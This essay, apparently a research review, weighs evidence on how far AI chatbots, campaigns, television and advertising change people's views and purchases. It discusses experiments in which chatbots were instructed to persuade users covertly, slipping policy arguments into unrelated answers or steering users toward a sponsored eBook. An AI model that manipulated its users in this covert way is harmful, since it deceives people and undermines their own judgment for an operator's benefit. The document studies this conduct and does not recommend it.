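Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the standard deviation of a 0–100 attitude rating is 25, the open conversation moved attitudes by about 9 points, which is close to what other experiments have found and suggests that Kalla's participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

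Much of the gap probably comes from exposure, because the stealth group's average includes everyone who used the chatbot, even people who never mentioned the economy. If a tenth of users brought up the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them as far as an open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. This result could therefore come from a chatbot that is very persuasive but rarely discusses the policy.

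The same would be true of a chatbot that often had the chance to persuade but argued weakly. A remark slipped into an answer about mortgage rates can't contain dozens of claims. Fading effects may matter too. Judging by the one-month follow-up from Hackenburg and colleagues, an exchange in the first week would probably have lost more than half its effect by the eighth week.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar argument and mentions a 2026 US campaign whose AI chatbot texted voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. Even if each person who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the strongest experiments, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points.

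In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part. AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people who will listen. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included.

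This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot substantially change its users' political views in two months without their noticing. I am less sure that this applies to other kinds of influence.

 

The chatbot had to wait for its users to bring up one economic policy, whereas a shopping assistant's users raise the subject whenever they shop. An operator could also have its chatbot introduce the topic. Even a small average effect can involve many people. If a chatbot with 100 million users changed the answers of 1% of them, it would affect a million people. However, if Kalla's three groups were about equal in size, sampling error alone is large enough that the true effect could be zero, or two or three times the estimate.

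### Trials of real political campaigns

Political campaigns had difficulty changing votes before chatbots existed. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 US field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine new studies. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% CI −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800.

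Their own studies largely remove the problem of exposure. Canvassers from the organisation Working America knocked on doors in both the treatment and control groups and opened with the same words. Once they had identified the voter, they gave the treatment group a political message and the control group an unrelated one. The researchers then compared the people in each group who had come to the door. Across the four experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. These voters had listened to a canvasser in person, so inattention can't be the whole reason that persuasion is weak in the field.

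Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can rely on party labels for the rest. The same canvassers did much better in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where party labels couldn't help voters choose, raising support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points. In existing experiments on ballot measures, which also lack party labels, the average effect was 3.23 points (95% CI 1.44 to 5.03).

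Timing also mattered. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. When they repeated the programme closer to the election, it had no detectable effect even at first.

Kalla and Broockman point out that their small effects can't be explained by each party's campaign cancelling out the other's, which would have been a success for strategy-stealing. An opposing campaign didn't know who was in the treatment group, so it couldn't have aimed its replies at those voters alone. But opposition could still have mattered, because voters in both groups had already heard from both parties, and one more message may have had little effect on them. If so, an AI-equipped persuader would gain the most on questions where nobody has made the opposing case, such as an obscure ballot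 measure or a family's choice of charity.

Large digital campaigns have also had small effects. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout among 2 million voters in five battleground states. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Turnout records don't show whom people voted for, so the advertisements could have changed some votes without changing turnout.

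In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues instead removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the election. They did this for a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The effects of the two parties' advertisements could have cancelled out, but the researchers also found no effect when they analysed Democrats and Republicans separately. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and fundraising was their most common purpose, so the trial is weak evidence about advertisements designed to win people over.

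Averages can also hide effects on small groups, as *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition would have. That estimate doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and they warn that exceptions like this one could be flukes.

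If testing does help, it favours whoever can test the most. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion did little to predict which were more persuasive. Campaigns had to run experiments to find out, and the benefits went mainly to those with enough money to show the winning advertisements widely.

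### Following a source for months

A few experiments have changed what people watch or follow for weeks or months. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, by Broockman and Kalla, describes one in which they paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative US channel, $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week in September 2020. The viewers learned about topics that Fox had covered less, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the changes largely faded.

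*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a longer trial that encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on social media between August and December 2024. Participants paid to keep up with creators who posted at least some political content moved towards more liberal policy positions. Creators who posted mostly about non-political topics had larger effects per political video, and their followers found them more trustworthy.

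This result is closer to Barnes's worry about AI companions than anything in the campaign trials. A companion would also spend most of its time on other subjects, and its user might trust its occasional political remarks for that reason. But Kalla's chatbot also talked mostly about other subjects, and it had little effect. People may not have formed much of a relationship with it in eight weeks, or the policy may not have come up often enough.

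### The persuasion rate of Fox News

Nobody can randomly assign people to ten years of television, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which some places received a channel earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. These studies usually measure the change in a whole town, including everyone who never watched. The persuasion rate corrects for this:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

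Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of people who act in places with and without the message, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares exposed to it in those places, and $y_0$ is the share who would act without any message. The first fraction converts the effect on a place into an effect on the people exposed, and the second is the usual adjustment for people who would have acted anyway.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the early spread of Fox News in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in about 20% of US towns added the channel. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in others.

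Take the lower figure, and suppose for illustration that the channel's arrival turned 6% of a town's voters into viewers and that half of voters would have voted Republican anyway. The persuasion rate is then

$$f = \frac{0.004}{0.06}\times\frac{1}{1-0.5} \approx 13\%$$

So the channel would have won over about one in eight of the viewers who weren't already going to vote Republican. That share depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. It would be 27% if viewers made up 3% of voters, and 4% if they made up 20%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's own estimates range from 3% to 28% for the same reason.

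Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) used differences in Fox News's channel number to estimate its effect on voting. People tend to watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies gave Fox different numbers in different places. Where its position led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 percentage points higher. That is a surprisingly large effect for so little television, more than a conversation on the doorstep has, but the average probably reflects a few households that watched much more, possibly for years.

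Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model of how viewers choose channels and how their views then change. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The 2008 effect would be large enough to decide most recent US presidential elections, but it is much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because it depends on the model's assumptions about an America without the channel. In the same model, Fox was better at moving its viewers to the right than its liberal rival MSNBC was at moving viewers to the left. This may show two sides getting different results from similar technology, though the channels' programmes and audiences also differed.

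### Television and what people want

People can vote for a different party without wanting different things. The number of children they have is better evidence of a change in what they want, and deciding how many to have is far more consequential than any decision in the experiments with AI.

In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that makes most of Brazil's soap operas. Its signal reached different parts of the country at different times over several decades. The families in its soap operas were much smaller than real Brazilian families, and most of the leading female characters under 50 had no children. Once an area could receive Globo, women there became about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a fall of around 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women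 and women in their middle and later childbearing years.

Parents in areas with Globo's signal were also much more likely to name babies after characters in that year's soap operas. This suggests that the programmes themselves had an influence, even if Globo's arrival coincided with other changes, such as better roads or schools.

Even so, what the women wanted may not have changed. Some might have already preferred small families and learned from television that other people would accept this. Many may also have been glad of the change. And the soap operas don't clearly count as persuasion, since a writer can give a character no children just to keep the plot simple. The study does show that years of stories can affect a major life decision without anyone making an argument.

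*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, found that television programmes with no political content affected how Italians later voted. Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, reached some towns earlier than others in the early 1980s, when it showed only entertainment. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, and his party did about a percentage point better in the towns that had received the network early. The advantage lasted for five elections.

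The effect came mainly from people who were very young or fairly old when Mediaset arrived, the two groups that watched the most television. Those who had watched as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less civic-minded, which Durante and colleagues think made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. The older viewers had grown attached to Mediaset's channels and kept watching when the channels later carried news that favoured Berlusconi.

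Neither explanation requires anyone to have argued for Berlusconi in the 1980s. The early programmes seem to have made people more open to later persuasion. In terms of the strategy-stealing assumption, this is a form of fragility that testing any single message would miss. An AI that people use from childhood could conceivably have a similar effect by doing much of their thinking for them, whether or not its maker planned to persuade them of anything.

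The political effect of German radio depended on who controlled it, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues. Access to radio slowed the growth of Nazi support while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, but helped the Nazis in the last competitive election, after Hitler became chancellor in 1933. Even with a state monopoly on broadcasting, the effect of the Nazis' later antisemitic broadcasts depended partly on what listeners already believed. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low.

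### Short campaigns and long exposure

The short and long studies differ in more than duration, so comparing them doesn't establish that persuasion works if it goes on for long enough, though that may be true.

A campaign trial measures what one more message adds for people who are already hearing plenty of others. It misses effects that depend on repetition, which Kalla and Broockman accept campaigns may have. It also largely misses the effects of people persuading their neighbours or politicians changing their positions in response. A comparison of whole towns can capture all of these, which is one reason to expect larger effects in natural experiments even if each hour of exposure is no more persuasive.

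However, natural experiments are easier to get wrong. They assume that places with early and late access would otherwise have changed in the same way, and researchers can check this only for the characteristics they have data on. There is probably also some selection in what gets studied, since economists have good reason to investigate Fox News and Berlusconi's network, which both became politically important, and less reason to investigate a channel that changed nothing. Kalla and Broockman, by contrast, asked other researchers for unpublished work and heard of at least five more experiments that had found no effect.

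The long-run effect of everyday chatbots depends largely on whether small changes accumulate. Suppose stealth persuasion adds 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated change survives each period. The total then approaches $0.034/(1-r)$. If 30% survives, the total levels off at about 0.05 standard deviations, which hardly matters. If 90% survives, it levels off at 0.34, almost as much as the effect of Kalla's open conversation, and stays there as long as people keep using the chatbot. The effects of single conversations fade, which suggests the lower figure, but the five elections in Italy suggest that some influences last far longer. A trial would probably have to run for several years to show which pattern chatbots follow.

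## What commercial advertising does to consumer choice

Companies have tried to persuade people on a huge scale for more than a century, and shops keep good records of what people buy. One more advertisement for an established brand changes its sales very little. It is harder to tell whether buyers lose anything when an advertisement does change what they buy, because that depends on why they respond to it.

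### Why people respond to advertisements

In 2013, the US pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to ask why anyone pays the extra $4.30. Bagwell's survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) groups economists' answers into three kinds. Advertising may change what people want, tell them something useful, or add something to the product itself.

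The most common view among economists in the first half of the twentieth century was that advertising changes tastes. If so, the Bayer buyer has probably wasted $4.30. In 1950, Nicholas Kaldor accepted that advertisements contain some information, but pointed out that it comes from an interested party. Buyers also get advertising free with the product and never say how much of it they want, so firms may well supply too much. Kaldor expected large firms to keep pulling ahead because they could afford more advertising. The extra sales would pay for still more advertising, until a few firms dominated each market. If he was right, the strategy-stealing assumption would already fail in ordinary commerce, because a small firm could copy its larger rival's methods and still lose market share.

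John Kenneth Galbraith took the argument further in *The Affluent Society* (1958). If firms create the wants their products satisfy, he argued, then producing more doesn't show that people are better off. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that nearly all wants beyond food, shelter and sex depend on outside influence. People wouldn't want to read novels if none existed, he wrote, but this doesn't make novels worthless. Hayek agreed that producers try to shape tastes, but thought no single producer could determine what people want, because each is one influence among many.

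Hayek's point about novels is convincing. His point about producers is closer to a factual claim, and it depends on there being many persuaders with similar abilities. It would be much weaker if most people got their product advice from one company's AI.

George Stigler and other economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, argued in the 1960s that advertising mainly informs. Advertisements save buyers time in finding sellers and comparing prices, which forces firms to compete harder, so on this account buyers gain. Many advertisements contain no facts, but Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that the spending itself can be informative when people can judge a product only by using it. A company with a good yoghurt gains more from getting someone to try it, because that person will buy it again, so the products with the most advertising tend to be good. Buyers do well by responding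 to advertisements even if they don't work this out. But as Bagwell notes, this can fail if shoddy goods are cheaper to make, since their makers then earn more on each extra sale and may advertise the most.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1993 that people's tastes stay the same and that they consume advertising along with the product. An advertised watch brings its owner more prestige, and years of advertisements may make a Bayer tablet more comforting to take. In that case the $4.30 buys a real benefit. On this account, people watch even advertisements they don't enjoy because television companies in effect pay them with free programmes. Bagwell objects that nobody gets paid for seeing an unpleasant advertisement on a passing bus. The account is also hard to test, because almost any purchase is consistent with some hidden benefit.

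A Facebook experiment gives some idea of how much people mind advertisements. For years, the company has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,166 people, some with advertisements and some without, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no detectable difference between the groups. The advertisements might be nearly harmless, or they might annoy people about as much as they help them find things. The experiment measured how much people valued Facebook, so it is only weak evidence about whether they regretted what they bought.

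### Judging by old tastes or new ones

When persuasion changes what people want, it isn't obvious whether to judge the result by their old wants or their new ones. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1976) found that the choice of standard matters less than it seems when advertising raises a product's price.

Suppose a bar of soap costs $2 to make and 100 people each buy one for $4. The company then spends $100 on a campaign, raises the price to $5 and sells 110 bars. The ten extra bars go to people who used to value the soap at $3.50 on average and now value it at $5.50.

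| Who gains, and by what standard | Before paying for the campaign | After paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's profit | +$130 | +$30 |
| Everyone, by old tastes | +$15 | −$85 |
| Everyone, by new tastes | +$35 | −$65 |
| Everyone, if the first 100 buyers also enjoy each bar $1.50 more | +$185 | +$85 |

Of the company's $130, $100 comes from existing buyers, who each lose the extra dollar they now pay. The only new value comes from the ten extra bars. They cost $20 to make and are worth $35 to their buyers judged by their old tastes, or $55 judged by their new ones, so the campaign is a waste either way.

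Dixit and Norman get this result by using the same tastes to judge the situations before and after the campaign. By the new tastes, the first 100 buyers already had a soap worth at least $5 to them, so the campaign didn't benefit them. Critics reply that these people may really enjoy the soap more once it is prestigious. If that enjoyment is counted, as in the last row of the table, the campaign becomes worthwhile. The company would then run too few campaigns, because it can't charge for all the enjoyment it creates.

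Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out another gap in the calculation, which assumes that the right people were buying the soap to begin with. A campaign explaining that the soap is good for eczema might move bars from people who hardly care which soap they use to people who need it, and the calculation leaves out this gain.

Judging by old tastes and judging by new ones lead to similar verdicts when tastes change only a little. For the household that wanted to restore wetlands, the verdicts are opposite, because its new will is a complete loss by its old values and a success by its new ones. Dixit and Norman's method doesn't help in such a case.

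### Tests of the three accounts

Prices offer one test of whether advertising builds loyalty, which would let companies charge more, or helps people compare sellers, which should lower prices. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) compared US states that banned advertisements for glasses with states that didn't. In a 1963 survey, people paid about 25% more for glasses in states with complete bans than in states with no restrictions, and roughly twice as much in the most restrictive states as in the least restrictive ones. States with bans may also have protected opticians from competition in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. The result is also stronger evidence about advertisements that mention prices than about, for example, perfume advertisements.

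Another test is to see who responds to advertising. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, reasoned that information about a product should mainly affect people who have never tried it, while prestige should affect everyone. In purchase records for a new brand of yoghurt, advertising mainly affected people who had never tried it. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, reached the same conclusion with a model of how shoppers learn from eating the product. However, a new yoghurt favours the informative account, because at first almost nobody knows anything about it.

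Advertising that informs people should sometimes put them off a product, which purely persuasive advertising shouldn't do. Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, found that advertisements for television shows sometimes put viewers off, since they can tell viewers that a show isn't for them. They estimated that seeing one advertisement reduced a viewer's chance of missing the best available option by about 10%, though that number relies heavily on their model of what viewers want.

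Almost everyone has heard of aspirin, so the Bayer puzzle needs a different test. Bronnenberg and colleagues matched US households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of what the shoppers knew. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedy purchases, but 9% of pharmacists' purchases. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every brand bought the store brand 19 percentage points more often than those who could name none, after controlling for income and where and when they shopped.

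Education and income don't explain this. Nurses knew much more than lawyers about headache remedies, despite having less schooling and lower pay. Chefs chose own-brand products for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda purchases, compared with 60% for other people. Knowing about painkillers didn't make people buy more own-brand versions of these staples. Outside a few such staples, expertise made little difference to food shopping. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced purchases of national brands by only 2% on average.

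In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, the big brands would lose half their profits if every shopper chose headache remedies the way a pharmacist does and prices stayed the same. Shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on these products. This assumes that experts and other shoppers get the same real benefit from the brand. A shopper whose headache goes away faster because she trusts Bayer might be worse off if she learned the truth.

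It also isn't clear how much of the mistake comes from advertising. The evidence that knowledge matters more in heavily advertised categories is only suggestive, and people may assume that a higher price means better quality. Still, painkiller advertisements do little to correct the mistake. *Information content of advertising* (2025) found that larger brands put less information in their advertisements, and that advertisements comparing a product with its rivals contained more. So challengers may provide much of the information in advertising.

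The informative account explains advertising for new products and advertising of prices well. It explains poorly why people buy an old brand that costs three times as much as an identical product. The people who overpay are those who don't know, as a pharmacist does, that the two products are the same.

### How much advertising changes sales

Economists usually measure advertising's effect on sales with an advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales caused by a 1% change in advertising. If the elasticity stays at 0.01 as spending grows, doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by about 0.7%.

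Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the elasticity of sales with respect to television advertising for 288 established US brands of packaged goods between 2010 and 2014. Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, which makes the effect of advertising hard to isolate. But they buy most television slots in bulk and well in advance, so the week and place in which an advertisement runs are partly accidental. The estimates use this accidental variation, after removing differences between shops, seasons and months. Comparing shops on either side of the borders between television markets gave almost the same results.

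| Estimate | Elasticity | Effect of doubling advertising on sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of the 288 brands | −0.041 | −2.8% |
| Median | 0.014 | +1.0% |
| Mean | 0.023 | +1.6% |
| 90th percentile | 0.092 | +6.6% |
| Average in US experiments from the 1980s | 0.05 | +3.5% |
| Average in older reviews of published studies | More than 0.15 | More than 11% |

About two-thirds of the 288 estimates of advertising's effect on sales were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 26% were clearly positive, and 7% were clearly negative. Advertising probably seldom reduces sales, so many of the negative estimates may be noise.

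Advertising with effects this small rarely makes money. The median brand spent $10.5 million a year on television advertising and sold $341 million of goods. Doubling its advertising at the median elasticity would bring in about $3.3 million of extra sales. With a 30% margin, that is $1 million of profit for $10.5 million of spending, a loss of about 90 cents on every extra dollar. Shapiro and colleagues themselves calculated a median loss of 88% on a typical week of advertising, with only 12% of brands making money on it.

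The return on all of a brand's advertising, compared with none, was better. The median brand lost 57% of what it spent, and about a third of brands made a profit on it. For a brand with the median budget and sales, a 57% loss implies that television advertising produced about 4% of its sales. This estimate combines medians from different brands, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Firms may keep spending because managers' careers depend on advertising, or because they believe the older studies; at an elasticity of 0.15, doubling the median brand's budget would roughly break even. Firms also have trouble finding out that they are wrong. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) examined 25 online experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. A typical campaign cost 14 cents a person. To earn a 25% return, it had to raise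 purchases by 35 cents a person, but purchases averaged $7 a person, with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect a campaign with that return 74% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about two million people. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

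Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is much easier than running a randomized experiment, but much more misleading. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000 to buy. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the company aims it at people who were already 10% more likely to buy, that existing difference could be 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect.

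eBay found out how costly this confusion can be. In experiments that Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), the company stopped paying for advertisements that appeared when people searched for "eBay". Nearly all of the lost visitors (99.5%) clicked on the free search result instead. It then stopped its other Google search advertisements in some US regions and found that they had been losing 63 cents on the dollar. New and infrequent customers did respond, as Ackerberg's yoghurt buyers had, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

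Advertising on social media seems to work somewhat better, but its effects are just as easy to overestimate. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer analysed 663 Facebook experiments in *Close Enough?* (2023). The median campaign raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%. When they estimated the same campaigns' effects with one of the best non-experimental methods, using more than 5,000 facts about each user, the median was 24%.

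None of this rules out a large effect from a century of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues count each advertisement's effect for up to a year, and they deliberately remove long-standing differences between places. If Bayer stopped advertising tomorrow, its sales might barely change for a while, even if past advertising is the reason people pay three times as much for it. The study's results also may not apply to new products.

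### What AI would have to add

Shapiro and colleagues estimate that television advertising would have to become 5.37 times as effective for a week of ads to pay for itself, for the median brand with a positive advertising elasticity. They think better targeting could help, since television mostly shows everyone in an area the same ad. So far, measured gains from better data and AI-written text are much smaller than the increase needed.

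Online companies already target individuals, which gives some idea of what good data is worth. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, by Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues, tested the value of such data with more than 70,000 advertisers. Without data about what people did on other websites and apps, the median cost of winning a customer on Facebook and Instagram rose by roughly a third.

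The largest field test of AI-written advertisements also took place on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Meta trained a model on records of which advertisements people had clicked, and offered it to advertisers to rewrite their text. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with this model than with an earlier one trained to imitate good advertisements. The trial compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either compares with a human writer.

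*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared working with an AI to working with a human partner. Pairs of people, and people working with an AI, made advertisements for documents, and the researchers ran 2,000 of them on X. Overall, the advertisements made with AI performed about as well as those made by pairs of people. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes what appears to be the same test, in which 1,152 of the advertisements came from people working with AI and ran in 400 separate areas. X's software chose who saw each advertisement, so small differences in performance could reflect the audience as much as the advertisement. The researchers measured clicks and reading time, and viewers did not have to buy anything.

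A laboratory comparison was a little more favourable to AI. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose between advertisements aimed at particular personalities, and those written by AI got 51.1% of the clicks. Of the two advertisements written to appeal to neurotic people, the AI's got 24.9% of all clicks and the human one 17.0%. Of the two written for people open to new experiences, the human one did better. A second experiment used general appeals, such as appeals to authority, instead of personality targeting, and AI's share rose to about 59%. But people look at advertisements far more closely when they have to choose between them than they would at home.

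As a rough upper guess, suppose the gains from tracking data and from Meta's rewriting tool both carried over fully to sales of the median television brand. Advertising would then be about 1.4 times as effective, and doubling it would raise sales by 1.4% instead of 1.0%. Even if advertising were 5.37 times as effective, doubling it would raise sales by only about 5%. An increase of that size would matter a lot to a company's profits and to its closest rivals, but it would hardly amount to control over what people buy.

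AI could also make advertisements cheaper to write and film, though companies, like political campaigns, would still have to pay for people's attention. This might even help small firms, because any Facebook advertiser can use the same rewriting tool as a multinational. But small firms are less able to learn which advertisements work. Meta routinely runs experiments that need millions of people, which a local shop can't do, and Lewis and Rao expected experimentation to favour very large firms for this reason.

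It would be a bigger change if companies persuaded people through something other than advertisements. In the eBook experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 27% to 61%. At an elasticity of 0.014, no advertising budget could do that. A chatbot can respond to what the shopper says, and it describes the competing products too. Low advertising elasticities are therefore good evidence about the effect of AI that makes better advertisements, but rather weak evidence about the effect of AI that people ask for advice.

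### Switching brands, spending more and wanting more

An extra sale that Bayer gains from advertising may replace a sale for CVS, use money the household would otherwise have saved, or come from someone who has started to want something new. The losses in these three cases, if any, are very different.

Most of the evidence suggests that advertising leads consumers to switch brands. Jean-Jacques Lambin's 1976 study of 107 brands in eight European countries, which Bagwell describes, found that a brand's advertising raised its own sales and that rivals' advertising lowered them. Rivals often responded with more advertising, and the effects tended to cancel out. This roughly fits the strategy-stealing assumption, though at some expense to everyone involved.

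Kaldor's prediction that large firms would keep pulling ahead has also not held up very well. Several studies found that market shares were less stable where firms advertised more. When the US banned television advertising for cigarettes in 1970, the leading brands stopped losing market share, which suggests that advertising had been helping their smaller rivals. Some small firms, however, do struggle to match an established brand's advertising.

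Advertising can expand the market for a whole type of product. According to Bagwell, studies found that it did for oranges and cars in the US, but not for instant coffee in the UK. Studies of American cigarettes disagreed with each other.

There is even less sign that advertising affects total spending. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) tested whether changes in total US advertising helped predict later changes in total consumption. They found no clear evidence that they did, and some evidence that firms advertise more after people start spending more. One test on national totals could easily miss a small effect. But Lewis and Rao calculate that for all US advertising to pay for itself, it would have to cause $3,500 to $5,500 of purchases per household every year. Companies could plausibly take that much business from each other, but it is much less plausible that the average household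 would otherwise have saved all that money.

These studies are weakest on whether advertising changes what people want. Advertising's effect on a brand's sales mostly disappears within six to nine months, which is hard to reconcile with a deep change in anyone's values. But the studies usually compare places and weeks with more advertising to those with less. If a century of advertising had taught a whole country to want bigger houses and newer clothes, this comparison would not detect it, because every place would have changed together.

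So Galbraith's broadest claim remains largely untested, and it could still be true even if competing brands' advertisements cancel each other out. When Coca-Cola and Pepsi advertise against each other, perhaps neither gains any customers, but people still see twice as many advertisements for sugary drinks and hardly any for tap water.

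## AI persuasion already in use

By late 2026, political campaigns, governments, advertisers and criminals were all using AI to persuade people. It is fairly easy to find out how they use it, and sometimes what they spend, but much harder to find out whether it changed what anyone did, because there is usually no control group.

### The 2026 US midterms

US campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle, which implies about $60,000 then. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

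These AI-generated advertisements made up less than 3% of ad spending in the election. Total spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The true share is higher, because researchers can only count the AI use they recognise. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for advertisements with AI disclaimers and looked for AI visuals. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) records at least 164 AI advertisements by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Michael Franz, the project's co-director, explained in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the federal government and many states don't require labels. The project therefore catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama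 pats him on the back, but misses subtler uses. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

The subtler uses of AI may matter more. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns using AI to predict how voters would respond to an advertisement, and a platform called MiroFish that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. If simulated voters could replace even some of campaigns' experiments to find their best advertisements, campaigns could test far more messages. But these forecasts are only useful if they are accurate, and the praise Axios quotes comes from a Republican strategist.

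Before the election, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought the AI-generated political advertisements were working. After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the advertisements had not swayed voters and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

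None of this testimony is strong evidence. Consultants have reason to talk up a new tool before an election, and a party that has just lost badly may conclude that nothing it tried worked. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made advertisements, but an advertisement can persuade people who dislike it.

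A few campaigns also used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. They gave a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people, and it could hold thousands of conversations a day. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns used the models to record what voters cared about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

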